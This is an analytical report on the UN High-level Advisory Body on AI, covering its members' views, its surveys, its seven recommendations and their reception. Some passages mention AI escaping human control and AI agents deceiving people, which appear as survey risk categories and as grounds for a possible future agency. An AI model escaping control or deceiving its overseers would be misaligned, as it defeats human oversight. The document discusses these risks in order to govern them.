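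Dignum wrote the submission with four co-authors, and it came too late to affect the final report. It is best read as evidence of what one former member and her colleagues hoped the Panel would become. The Panel's 40 seats fall within the range they proposed, but this is weak evidence of influence, since the range was wide and many others answered the same consultation.

Myllymäki emphasized binding rules more. In an interview for FCAI's *Even the digital world needs rules* (2024), he called the European Union's laws on AI, data and digital services the right thing to do. He hoped that Europe could regulate without harming innovation, but insisted that a fair and democratic market needs ground rules. These laws are regional, so his support for them does not imply that he wanted a world regulator.

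Nelson took a softer line on regulation. She wrote that people can see it as punitive, whereas governance also includes technical standards, professional norms and policies that set out the future a society wants. According to her, either individual institutions or a network of them could carry out the functions the Advisory Body had identified. When a journalist asked whether the recommendations would be binding, Ndiaye replied that it was up to each member state to take them into account.

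Co-chair Carme Artigas, who was not a scientist, made the clearest statement on an international agency for AI. She opposed one in November 2024, as Burleigh (2024) reported in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency for AI*. Neither Hall nor Dignum had made as definite a case for or against one. The scientists' public statements therefore provide no evidence that the body's caution about an agency came from them.

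### Open and closed development

Krause argued that safety research depends on openness, because researchers can look for bias and flaws only if they know what went into a model. In 2023 he saw signs that companies were already becoming more secretive. In the same interview, Alexander Ilic, the ETH AI Center's executive director, discussed tests and certificates for AI systems and argued that researchers should also train new language models transparently themselves.

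Krause sits on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint project of ETH Zurich and EPFL that includes work on large language models. The two universities also set up an institute to support the project, focused on transparency and open-source development, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The Board allocated 20 million Swiss francs to the initiative for 2025 to 2028.

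A developer can be open about a model by describing its data and methods, or by also releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. Releasing weights makes independent research easier but also helps people who want to remove safeguards. Krause's 2023 interview dealt with transparency in general, not with whether to release weights, so his case against secrecy is not necessarily a case for releasing the most capable models.

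Dignum focused on the power of companies. She told the Carnegie Council that academic and non-profit groups were contributing significantly to generative AI, and objected to treating the technology as the property of large firms. She also criticised the involvement of the company Anthropic in a Vatican document on AI, in part because she thought civil society and the workers who label data had too little say in it. Myllymäki was mainly interested in smaller systems that a country such as Finland could build for itself. An open model might help with that, but he argued for local languages and lower costs rather than for openness itself.

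Rajani's employer depended on developers sharing their models, which gave her practical knowledge of open source and her company a commercial interest in it. This does not establish her own views. Hall and Hawes listed open source among the themes that the members would examine after the interim report, but did not take a side.

### Developing countries and the power of companies

Hall, Dignum, Myllymäki and Ndiaye agreed most closely on the exclusion of poorer countries. According to FCAI, only seven of the UN's 193 member states belonged to all the large international initiatives on AI governance, and 119, or 62 per cent, belonged to none. Myllymäki concluded that the UN was the natural place for an inclusive process. He said that countries of the Global South had most of the world's population and rightly wanted to develop AI products instead of only consuming them and supplying data.

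The researchers meant different things by inclusion. For Ndiaye, an important purpose of the recommendations was to give countries of the Global South places to make their voices heard. Dignum wanted AI to benefit everyone and warned that it could otherwise deepen inequality. Hall and Hawes extended inclusion to poor and excluded people in every country, including rich ones. In a separate article, *A global voice on Artificial Intelligence*, Hall called for more discussion of what AI means for the world beyond the technology companies of the major powers.

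Myllymäki's version also covered small, wealthy countries. He recalled learning during the body's discussions that people have a human right to their culture, including their language, religion and values. He thought it was legitimate to worry that Californian companies might not respect these. He proposed that small countries build "culturally diverse AIs" in their own languages. Finland has universities and money for this, but many of the 119 excluded countries have far less of both. Unless they also had computing power and training, a seat in a UN forum would do little for them.

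The researchers differed more in their views of the technology companies. In August 2024 a journalist asked whether technology firms had too much say in the Advisory Body. Ndiaye replied that it was useful to hear their views alongside those of governments, academics and the Global South, and that he saw no problem with including them. In her later interview, Dignum said the heads of large technology companies controlled both the direction of AI and the public story about it. She called the scale of investment a gamble and compared it to a pyramid scheme.

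Ndiaye's and Dignum's remarks are partly compatible, since Ndiaye was defending the presence of a few company employees on an advisory group and Dignum was criticising the concentration of money and decisions in the industry. But their remarks suggest different instincts about how to govern the industry. Ndiaye expected companies to contribute to a common solution, while Dignum stressed that companies' interests often conflict with the public's.

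Dignum also said that people in Gaza, Ethiopia or Nigeria had more central problems than AI. She would treat AI as part of wider problems such as poverty, war and climate change. This is in slight tension with her lab's call for a new UN fund for AI governance, since money and diplomatic attention are limited. However, she also argued that international bodies were the right place to decide who benefits from AI.

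### Recollections of serving and claims about influence

In September 2024, Dignum gave one of the more specific recollections of the body's work. She told Olsson that it had been challenging and rewarding, and that regions saw AI differently, with some concentrating on economic growth and others on ethics and threats to human rights. She said her own role was sometimes to keep the group focused and remind it not to get caught up in hype. She did not claim to have written or changed a particular recommendation.

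Myllymäki, a machine-learning professor, recalled that much of the discussion was about human rights, respect for the law and cultural values. His account suggests that he learned from lawyers and other colleagues as well as advising them. He thought it was almost too obvious to say that human rights apply to AI, but he thought repeating it in different settings would strengthen the message.

Hall had limited expectations of the final report. Before it appeared, she hoped it would "at the very least" start meaningful conversations about global governance. She had also sought outside criticism of the interim report by inviting public responses and chairing an expert workshop in London in February 2024, hosted jointly by the Royal Society, the Advisory Body and Responsible AI UK. Krause does not appear to have published any recollection of his time on the body.

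Nelson wrote that the Compact had begun to integrate the body's recommendations, and gave the scientific panel and the global dialogue as examples. FCAI went further and said, in its own words rather than in a quotation from Myllymäki, that the recommendations "were included" in the Compact. Neither account explains how the recommendations reached the governments that negotiated the text. The governments could not have got them from the final report, which came out too late.

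Artigas was more careful before publication, telling the press conference that the members had shared a lot of information with member states but that the body itself was not involved in the parallel negotiations on the Compact. She overstated the case when she described the recommendations as based entirely on science and evidence. Evidence can show that 119 countries are missing from AI initiatives, but it cannot settle whether the remedy should be a fund, a forum or an agency.

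She also hinted at disagreement behind closed doors. A co-chair sometimes had to act like a referee, she said, which had not been easy, though she was happy with the resulting compromises. The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI allowed for such differences, since no member was expected to endorse every point. In their recollections, Dignum, Myllymäki, Ndiaye and Nelson do not name any recommendation they opposed or any colleague they argued against.

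## How the body wrote its two reports

The Advisory Body first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after its launch, according to its draft slides. It published its interim report less than eight weeks later. The members split the work among five working groups, on opportunities, risks, norms and values, international institutions, and the compatibility of different countries' rules. They also chose ten themes that cut across the groups, such as gender, open source and the future of work. The interim report names the groups but not their members, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nine AI scientists worked together on risks or were spread across all five groups.

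In January 2024 co-chair James Manyika told journalists in Davos that, "by one count", the members had held 400 meetings among themselves in just over two months. The slides mention more than 40 working group meetings, and the final report records more than a hundred virtual discussions over the whole year, so Manyika's figure probably includes informal calls between a few members. The full group met in person three times: in New York on 7 and 8 December 2023, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024, and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Guterres said in Davos that he had taken part in one of the meetings.

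### Chairs, rapporteurs and staff

Four members had named roles. Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas of the Spanish government were co-chairs. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center were co-rapporteurs. In UN practice, a rapporteur is the member responsible for turning a group's discussions into a report. Schaake was the only one of the four with a university post, and she worked on policy.

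The terms of reference do not mention rapporteurs, and the interim report's list of members gives no role except co-chair. The body may have created the role of rapporteur for the final report. The terms of reference did require an executive committee with a seat for every stakeholder group: governments, companies, civil society and academia. Neither report lists the committee's members. Academia's representative may have been an AI scientist, Schaake or another of the body's scholars of law, philosophy or social science.

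The secretariat, in the Technology Envoy's office, arranged meetings and helped with drafting. It also asked outside organisations for comments on the interim report, as the OECD (2024) noted in its submission. For two surveys, it drew up the invitation lists, ran the surveys and sorted the written answers. Much of the outside evidence therefore passed through UN officials before it reached the members. In the final report, the members thanked UN staff for candid assessments of what the organisation could and could not do.

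No minutes or drafts are public, so the best clues to who wrote what are passages that resemble something a member had said or written. The clearest clue concerns the decision to propose functions in the interim report but no institution. According to the United Nations transcript of the Davos event, some members wanted to "put a marker down" because they feared nobody would care about the report otherwise. Schaake argued that it would be inappropriate to claim to know how to govern AI globally after about six weeks of meetings. Manyika singled her out as one of the most thoughtful voices in that discussion.

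Bremmer said at the same event that his biggest concern was AI trained on people's individual data, which he expected to transform human beings within a few years. A box in the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attributes much the same view to "some Advisory Body members", who thought such systems "may reflect an inflection point for human beings". Another box, on the economy, cites an article that Manyika wrote with the economist Michael Spence. The report's summary uses the phrase "missed uses", meaning failures to take up beneficial AI, which Manyika told journalists had stuck with him.

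These clues link parts of the text to three of the four members in leading posts, but not to any AI scientist. The comparison is uneven because the leaders spoke to journalists about the drafting more often than their colleagues did. A researcher could have rewritten whole paragraphs in a working group without leaving any public trace.

### What "majority consensus" meant

Both reports describe their contents as a "majority consensus" and say that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". "Unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous". A majority consensus is a weaker standard than the consensus governments seek in the General Assembly, since a majority could keep a passage that a minority disliked.

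The terms of reference contain no voting rule and no procedure for recording dissent. A member who disagreed could press for different wording, accept the text, or criticise it in public afterwards. Even a passage on a technical subject is therefore not proof that the scientists agreed with it. Thirty of the 39 members were not AI scientists, so a sentence could have had majority support even if all nine scientists opposed it, though there is no evidence that this happened.

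When the Financial Times asked in Davos what the members had disagreed about, Manyika gave three examples. Unlike members from richer countries, those from the Global South tended to be optimistic about AI and worried about being left out. Some members wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on present ones. The group also argued about how soon to move from functions to institutions.

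Manyika said the argument about long-term risks did not last long. The interim report dealt mostly with other matters but said the possibility of "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out. In the final report, the members said they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, but they left open the possibility of stronger institutions if the dangers grew.

Schaake described the group as strikingly harmonious, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony called the process one of learning rather than disagreement. Both spoke beside the Secretary-General at an event promoting the interim report, so they had good reason to play down conflict. The members were a little more open in the final report, where they wrote that they had sometimes hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had decided to pursue both.

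### How outside scientists were heard

The final report lists 47 engagements that the members and the secretariat took part in between January and May 2024. They include meetings about the interim report and appearances at events such as the World Economic Forum and the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair. Three were sessions with prominent scientific institutions. In two of these, the body consulted the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group of scientists, on 8 January and met with Mila, the Montreal AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, on 14 February. The list gives only a date and a region for these two sessions, so what the scientists said and whether it mattered are unknown.

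The workshop in London on 28 February, which Wendy Hall chaired, is better documented. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024) summarises the discussion, which covered four of the interim report's seven functions. The society's staff wrote the summary and sent it to the Advisory Body as feedback. It does not necessarily represent the views of any participant.

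The summary questions the interim report's main scientific model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Evidence and indicators on climate change are relatively stable, whereas AI changes constantly, so a body copied from the IPCC might not suit AI. One alternative was for the UN to bring together the new national AI safety institutes and collect other organisations' assessments. The participants also saw a tension between the time needed to reach a legitimate international consensus and the speed of AI development. They wanted a forum for a range of scientific opinions as well as a search for agreement.

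They raised practical problems too. Unlike in international aviation, companies can sell AI without sharing safety information, so they would need a reason to cooperate with an assessment. It was also unclear what counts as an AI incident. The crash of a self-driving car, for example, might be a matter for transport investigators, AI specialists or both.

The Advisory Body kept the IPCC as a precedent in its final report, but also proposed to work with other research efforts and to identify questions that needed more research. These changes fit the workshop's advice, but the workshop may not have caused them, because many other people commented on the same proposals.

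The body's "deep dives" reached more experts. According to the final report, it held 18 of these discussions, with more than 500 participants, although the report's annex lists 19 sessions between 29 March and 24 May. On either count, an average session had fewer than 30 people. Three sessions dealt with peace and security, two with agriculture and two with technical standards, and one was for faith groups. Most were about the uses and effects of AI rather than how the technology works.

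A consultation session on 1 May about open source and the direction of AI was an exception, because the final report directly connects it with a judgement about the technology. The members wrote that the session supported their belief that the future of the technology was still open. They contrasted a future of ever larger models from fewer companies with one of many small and medium-sized models, and said their recommendations aimed to make the second more likely.

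Anyone could also comment in writing until 31 March 2024 (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023), and more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals did so. The online form left little room for technical argument. *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* (Saad, 2024) reproduces a question about opportunities that allowed 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words.

The UN reports more than 2,000 participants across all consultations. It does not say how many were AI researchers, or whether it counted people twice if they attended a session and also answered a survey.

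### The Risk Global Pulse Check

At the Advisory Body's request, the Technology Envoy's office ran a survey of experts on AI risks, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office drew the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the members, including people who had joined the deep dives. While the survey was open, it invited more experts, particularly from regions with less of a voice in debates on AI. People who had already answered recommended some of them.

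The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half (175) were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group. Another 67 were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. About 45 per cent were women. Respondents could report several kinds of expertise. About three quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, and 127 (36 per cent) reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

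The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. Half said their concern had increased in the previous three months, and almost all the others said it had not changed. Most expected technical change (74 per cent) and adoption (89 per cent) to accelerate.

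Respondents then rated 14 kinds of harm on a five-point scale:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 51% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 46% |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% | 48% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 42% |
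| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% | 38% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 33% |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 37% |
| Use by companies that harms customers or users | 61% | 29% |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 55% | 26% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% | 27% |
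| Harms to workers | 52% | 22% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 16% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% | 11% |

The lower totals are sums of rounded percentages and could be off by a percentage point. Unintended autonomous actions, which included loss of human control and deception by AI agents, ranked second to last. The shortage of technical respondents does not explain this, because people who had trained or developed AI rated the danger less than a tenth of a point lower than everyone else did. Ratings differed more by region, averaging 3.28 outside the Western group and 2.95 within it. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, especially human rights violations.

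The time limit in the question probably lowered the rating for loss of control. The question covered the 18 months to November 2025, so a researcher who feared a catastrophe in 2035 could answer "not concerned" without contradiction. In May 2024, respondents were less concerned about this harm worsening soon than about most of the others, but they may still have considered it possible and serious.

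### What the sample can support

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called the survey "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". In the final report, it described the sample as strong and balanced. The sample was balanced between Western and other nationalities, but it was not necessarily representative, because the office did not draw names at random from the world's AI experts, and no complete list of them exists. The office also did not publish the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown.

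The 71 per cent figure therefore describes only the 348 people who responded in May 2024, and a conventional margin of error would be misleading. Experts who already took part in UN discussions of AI governance may have been more worried than their colleagues, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Some subgroups were also very small. Only 13 respondents came from Eastern Europe, so one or two people could noticeably change that region's average.

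The survey is better evidence that concern extended beyond one region or profession. Respondents with and without technical expertise averaged almost the same level of concern, 3.95 and 4.00 out of 5. The members used the differences by region and gender to argue for broad representation in the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. That argument depends only on the finding that experts from different backgrounds set different priorities.

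The UN's respondents rated their concern on a single scale, which leaves it unclear whether they thought a harm likely, severe or both. For a later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to rate both the probability and the severity of 24 risks. The UN's respondents answered once, while the later study used the Delphi method, with three rounds. Participants in a Delphi study can usually see the group's answers and revise their own between rounds, but the results still depend on whom the organisers invite.

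### From Singapore to the final text

The members met in Singapore three days after the survey closed. From there, Artigas presented six conclusions to an event in Geneva, according to the ITU's *AI Governance Day*. She called for reliable scientific information for policymakers, regular dialogue, cooperation on standards, support for the Global South, pooled resources and a coordinating mechanism. These points correspond to six of the final report's seven recommendations. The seventh, a framework for data, was not a separate item on her list.

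The outline was therefore largely in place by the end of May, before the main summer drafting period. The Pulse Check can have had little influence on it, because the office had only just finished collecting the answers. The deep dives and the Royal Society workshop came early enough to have had more influence.

A second survey, the opportunity scan, ran from 9 to 21 August, ending ten days before the final report was due. The Technology Envoy's office invited more than 1,000 people, again mainly through UN networks, and 121 from 38 countries responded, a response rate of at most 12 per cent. The questions covered only AI's positive effects, so the results cannot show whether respondents thought the benefits outweighed the harms.

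Respondents saw the greatest benefit so far in scientific discovery in richer countries, which they rated 3.31 on a scale where 3 meant a positive impact and 5 a transformative one. The 78 respondents who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries were asked the same question about those countries, and the average for science was 2.08, close to "minor positive impact". They also expected smaller benefits in poorer countries over the next three years, for economic growth, science and every development goal in the survey.

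## What the final report recommended

The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, makes seven recommendations. They respond to three problems that the members saw in the international governance of AI: most countries had no part in the main initiatives, the initiatives were poorly coordinated, and few commitments led to action.

| | Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | International scientific panel on AI | Assess what AI can do, its opportunities, its risks and what remains uncertain |
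| 2 | Policy dialogue on AI governance | Bring governments and other groups together twice a year |
| 3 | AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find gaps |
| 4 | Capacity development network | Link UN-affiliated centres that offer training, computing power and data |
| 5 | Global fund for AI | Help countries that lack computing power, data and testing tools |
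| 6 | Global AI data framework | Agree on definitions, principles and standards for training data |
| 7 | AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General |

Recommendations 3 to 6 deal mainly with compatibility and access. By mid-2024, the main international standards organisations had adopted 117 standards related to AI, but the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found no shared definitions of words such as fairness, safety and transparency. The members wanted the UN to help the existing organisations agree on terms, not to write more standards. The data framework could produce model contracts and technical arrangements instead of binding law.

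The fund is the only recommendation with a cost estimate. The members cited estimates of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions, which was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. Even the lower figure is about six times what donors gave that year to the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports all kinds of development work.

### How the scientific panel would work

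The panel would start with 30 to 50 members for an initial period of three to five years. Governments could nominate experts, and experts could nominate themselves, as they had for the Advisory Body. Members would be volunteers from several disciplines, serving in a personal capacity, with a balance of regions and genders. They would meet mostly online and perhaps twice a year in person.

The Advisory Body did not state who would appoint the panel's members, but it compared the process with its own selection, which suggests that the Secretary-General would. The Secretary-General would also review whether to extend the panel after its first period. Such a panel could probably have started without a vote in the General Assembly, but it would then have depended on the Secretary-General's continued support.

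The panel would produce three kinds of publication:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where they need more research
- a digest every three months on areas where AI could help to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks or serious gaps in governance.

Over five years, the panel's volunteers would have to produce five annual reports and 20 digests, plus any urgent work, which is a heavy load. The Advisory Body partly allowed for this by asking the panel only to summarise existing research, and its working groups could bring in extra experts and academic partners. The panel would also report more regularly on benefits than on dangers, because the digests cover useful applications while reports on new risks have no fixed timetable.

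A steering committee would draw up the research agenda, oversee resources and review the panel's output. These powers could matter as much as the choice of experts, since the panel can't warn governments about a risk it hasn't studied. The proposal does not specify who would sit on the committee or who would choose them.

Staff would come from the new AI office and from agencies such as ITU and UNESCO. The office would report to the Secretary-General and, as one of its first tasks, help recruit the panel. The Advisory Body's own secretariat had worked in much the same way. The members wrote that the panel should operate independently, particularly in its findings and conclusions, but they proposed no rule on conflicts of interest and did not exclude company employees.

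### Why the members wanted a panel

The main argument for the panel was that governments know much less about AI than the companies that build it. Mukherjee's Reuters article, *UN advisory body makes seven recommendations for governing AI*, began its description of the proposals with this reason.

The members gave several reasons for the imbalance. The field produces so much information that outsiders struggle to tell hype from real progress, which gives large companies an advantage over policymakers and the public. Fundamental research has also moved from universities to companies, partly because of the cost of computing power, so financial interests may influence which questions researchers study. Finally, weak scientific cooperation between countries can lead each to misjudge what the others are doing.

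The panel would write for scientists and the public as well as for governments. It could encourage more research in public institutions, and its annual survey of risks would help set the agenda for the policy dialogue. It would build on work by the OECD and on the AI safety report that Bengio led. The advisory body's members did not think such efforts were enough by themselves, because national and regional assessments leave many countries out of decisions about what to assess and how.

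A panel of this kind can sort good evidence from bad, but it can do much less to uncover what companies keep secret. The members hoped that researchers would use the UN as a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas and that companies would share information. Yet the panel would have no right to inspect a model or demand test results. If a company discovered a dangerous capability and kept quiet, the panel could learn of it only from a leak, an outside researcher or a government. Participants in the Royal Society's workshop had warned that companies would need a reason to cooperate, and the final design did not provide one.

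The panel looks more useful for disputes that depend on public information. For example, developers use the term "open-source AI" for models with very different levels of access, and the members thought corporate interests often influenced the definition. They asked the panel to coordinate work on a graded definition of openness so governments could make better-informed choices. This task needs independent experts but little confidential data.

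### Lessons from climate change and atomic radiation

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named four precedents for the panel: the IPCC, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, and bodies for biodiversity and Antarctic research. It took inspiration from their systematic methods but concluded that none was perfectly suited to AI and the UN should not copy any directly. It discussed the IPCC at some length but mentioned the radiation committee, which the General Assembly created in 1955, only by name.

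They borrowed the IPCC's division of labour, in which scientists assess existing research and governments decide elsewhere what to do about it. They likened the link between the panel and the policy dialogue to that between the IPCC and the UN's climate conferences. They also believed that writing the IPCC reports had built a common base of knowledge, made cooperation easier and steered the conferences towards concrete measures.

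The proposed AI panel would report every year, and the proposal gives governments no part in approving its findings. A full IPCC assessment, by contrast, takes roughly five to seven years, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The panel also differs from the radiation committee, whose members are states that send scientists to represent them.

The members did not explain each of these differences, but the pace of AI development is the most likely reason for the faster schedule. Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the findings harder for governments to reject afterwards. An independent AI panel would work faster and more freely, but governments would have less of a stake in its conclusions.

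### The twice-yearly dialogue

The policy dialogue would take place twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in cities such as New York and Geneva. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would lead one part of each meeting, on national approaches, and companies, civil society and others would contribute to another part. The members left open whether every government would attend or governments would take turns in a smaller group balanced by region.

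Participants would share good practice, try to make countries' rules more compatible, exchange information about serious incidents and discuss the panel's reports "as appropriate". Under that wording, governments could have left an unwelcome report off the agenda.

The case for the dialogue depended largely on the number of countries left out of international AI initiatives, which the final report put at 118 instead of FCAI's 119. They included 48 of the 54 African states but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group. The count covered seven initiatives outside the UN, among them the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the AI safety summits. Of the 75 UN members that belonged to at least one, only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. TRT World's *10 things to know about UN's 'Governing AI for Humanity'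 report* (2024) misreported these seven as the only UN members engaged in AI governance initiatives.

Support for the summits' declarations also changed between meetings. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, from the first summit in November 2023, but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. A UN forum would give every state a regular place to take part. The members also hoped it would discourage a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to compete, though a forum without binding powers could do so only by persuasion.

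In the part of the dialogue closest to a safety measure, governments would voluntarily share information about major AI incidents that had strained or overwhelmed their agencies. The members compared this to how states share information on nuclear safety through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and on disease through the World Health Organization (WHO).

Both of those systems are partly compulsory. A 1986 convention requires its parties to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and WHO rules require states to report certain health emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. The AI proposal includes no such duty or deadline. Governments that filed a report would also be admitting that they had struggled to cope, which few like to do. A near miss that a company fixed by itself would fall outside the category, although other developers might learn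 a lot from it.

The members suggested workshops on when to track and report incidents, which would address part of this problem. A forum that meets twice a year cannot serve as an emergency hotline, but the members hoped officials would make contacts there that they could call on in a crisis.

### The decision against an agency

The members considered the international AI agency mentioned in their terms of reference and decided against it for the time being. They concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Feedback on the interim report also suggested that states would need to agree on treaty obligations first, since inspectors need rules to enforce. They limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

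These reasons are mainly political and legal. The members did not claim to have shown that severe risks were remote, and they wrote that they did not know what the future would bring. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the scientists among them thought AI was.

The members also examined existing institutions that states might one day imitate:

| Model | What it offers | Limits the members saw |
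|---|---|---|
| IAEA | States share the benefits of nuclear energy and accept safeguards in return | Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that states largely control, while AI is spread across companies and countries and its use in weapons may be cheap and easy to hide |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Common safety standards, with market access as the incentive to comply | Aviation is an established technology with distinct civilian uses and a network of national regulators |
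| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Countries pool money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than experimental physics |
| Financial Action Task Force, which fights money-laundering | Peer review and damage to reputation encourage compliance without a treaty | None specific to this model |

They then named three developments that could justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
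- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than humans and which the members said did not exist in 2024.

These conditions are hard to apply. The first concerns a prospect that some scientists already considered real in 2023. Elsewhere in the report, the members wrote that nobody understood AI well enough to fully control its outputs. They must have had a more serious loss of control in mind, but they did not say how to measure it or who would decide that a condition had been met.

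In the meantime, they proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would look out for such developments. The panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. This is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the design, which devotes those digests to the development goals.

The members recognised that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, so they relied on regular assessments and discussion to prevent a surprise. But early warning helps only if states can act on it quickly. The members' own example is discouraging, since they traced international limits on chemical weapons over 94 years, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

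If states did create an agency, the members thought it could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. They did not recommend a structure or a timetable.

### Extinction and loss of control

The members wrote that some of the people they had consulted expected AI to bring boundless benefits, while others feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote in the summary links to a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The members did not say which group they thought was right, and they concentrated on the near term.

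The advisory body's method of classifying risks also left little room for extinction. Instead of ranking dangers, the body grouped them by who or what was vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy or the environment. Its examples include loneliness, unfair trials, distrust in elections and AI's interaction with nuclear and biological systems, but not human extinction or the escape of an AI system from human control. The method works well for showing that some risks are worse for children or marginalised groups, but it is less useful for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

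Loss of control gets more attention in the report. Pulse Check respondents ranked it near the bottom of the list of harms, but it is the first condition listed that might justify an agency. In a footnote, the members suggested that the policy dialogue could debate banning the development of uncontrollable systems, or requiring that someone be legally responsible for every system's consequences. They also wanted the dialogue to begin with different countries' risk thresholds and safety frameworks. This would have put severe risks on the UN's agenda, but the members left it to governments to propose any limits.

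The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was much firmer about weapons. It wrote that AI should not automate decisions to kill, and urged states to act on calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Some 120 states already supported such a treaty. The members were therefore willing to ask for binding limits where the danger was specific and many governments already supported limits.

### Reception and criticism

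Guterres fully endorsed the recommendations on the day of publication and called them a roadmap, according to TRT World, whose article otherwise mostly summarised the report. GZERO Media also summarised it in *The UN unveils plan for AI*, which disclosed that the outlet's founder, Ian Bremmer, had been one of the body's rapporteurs. Neither article is independent evidence that the proposals were good.

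During the consultations, several organisations asked the UN to create a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate. The members replied, in effect, that enforcement needed treaties and willing governments, and that the UN could strengthen its institutions later if the risks grew.

A year after the report, Stuart Russell, an AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley, backed a call for a binding international agreement, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI joins list of global challenges on agenda for UN meeting* (2025). He wanted developers to prove their systems safe before selling them, as the makers of medicines and nuclear power stations must. He suggested that UN governance could resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which works with safety regulators in different countries. His proposals were an alternative to the report's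 approach, though he was not responding to the report.

The members also admired ICAO's use of market access to enforce standards, so the disagreement is mostly about timing. Aviation already had national regulators for ICAO to coordinate. For AI, the members named only six countries and the European Union as examples of places that had set up dedicated institutes or offices. Proving safety also requires an agreed test, and the standards organisations had not agreed on what safety meant. Supporters of a treaty could answer that a binding deadline would push governments to create regulators and tests. They also point out that states have agreed on treaties banning nuclear testing and biological weapons.

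Other critics doubt that the UN can deliver even a modest programme. An article in World Politics Review called it fanciful to think of the UN as an effective world government, citing its failure to deter wars, the lack of progress on the Sustainable Development Goals and rising carbon emissions. These criticisms concern the UN in general, but they apply to any plan that depends on it.

The members conceded that the UN was "far from perfect", but defended its role on the grounds that it includes every country and has a basis in international law. They also wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was neither possible nor desirable. This defense is good against fears of a world government but weaker against doubts about effectiveness, because the UN's universal membership has not prevented the failures its critics list.

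A related objection is that seven recommendations are too many for an organisation whose members did not want to pay for an agency. The Advisory Body responded by proposing a small AI office that would borrow staff from existing agencies and support several projects at a lower cost than separate secretariats. That is plausible for the panel and the dialogue, which mainly need staff, meetings and travel, but it would not cover the global fund, which would need hundreds of millions of dollars a year in money or donated resources.

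## Where the idea of a scientific panel came from and how it entered the Global Digital Compact

Politicians, researchers and technology executives had been proposing an international panel on AI since 2018, usually with the IPCC as their model. The Advisory Body made a scientific panel the first of its seven recommendations, but the Compact's first draft had already included a panel more than five months before the Body's final report came out.

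### Proposals made before October 2023

In 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, compared to the IPCC. The two countries wanted the rest of the G7 to join. The United States held back at first because its officials feared that the group's advice would slow American companies. The project started in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members, including the United States.

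The expert groups of the Global Partnership on AI mostly ran practical projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. They did not regularly assess the science as the IPCC does. China never joined the partnership, and in July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. By then, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had examined nine initiatives for gaps, including the partnership. In its interim report, the body concluded that no authoritative institution yet made independent and inclusive assessments of where AI was heading.

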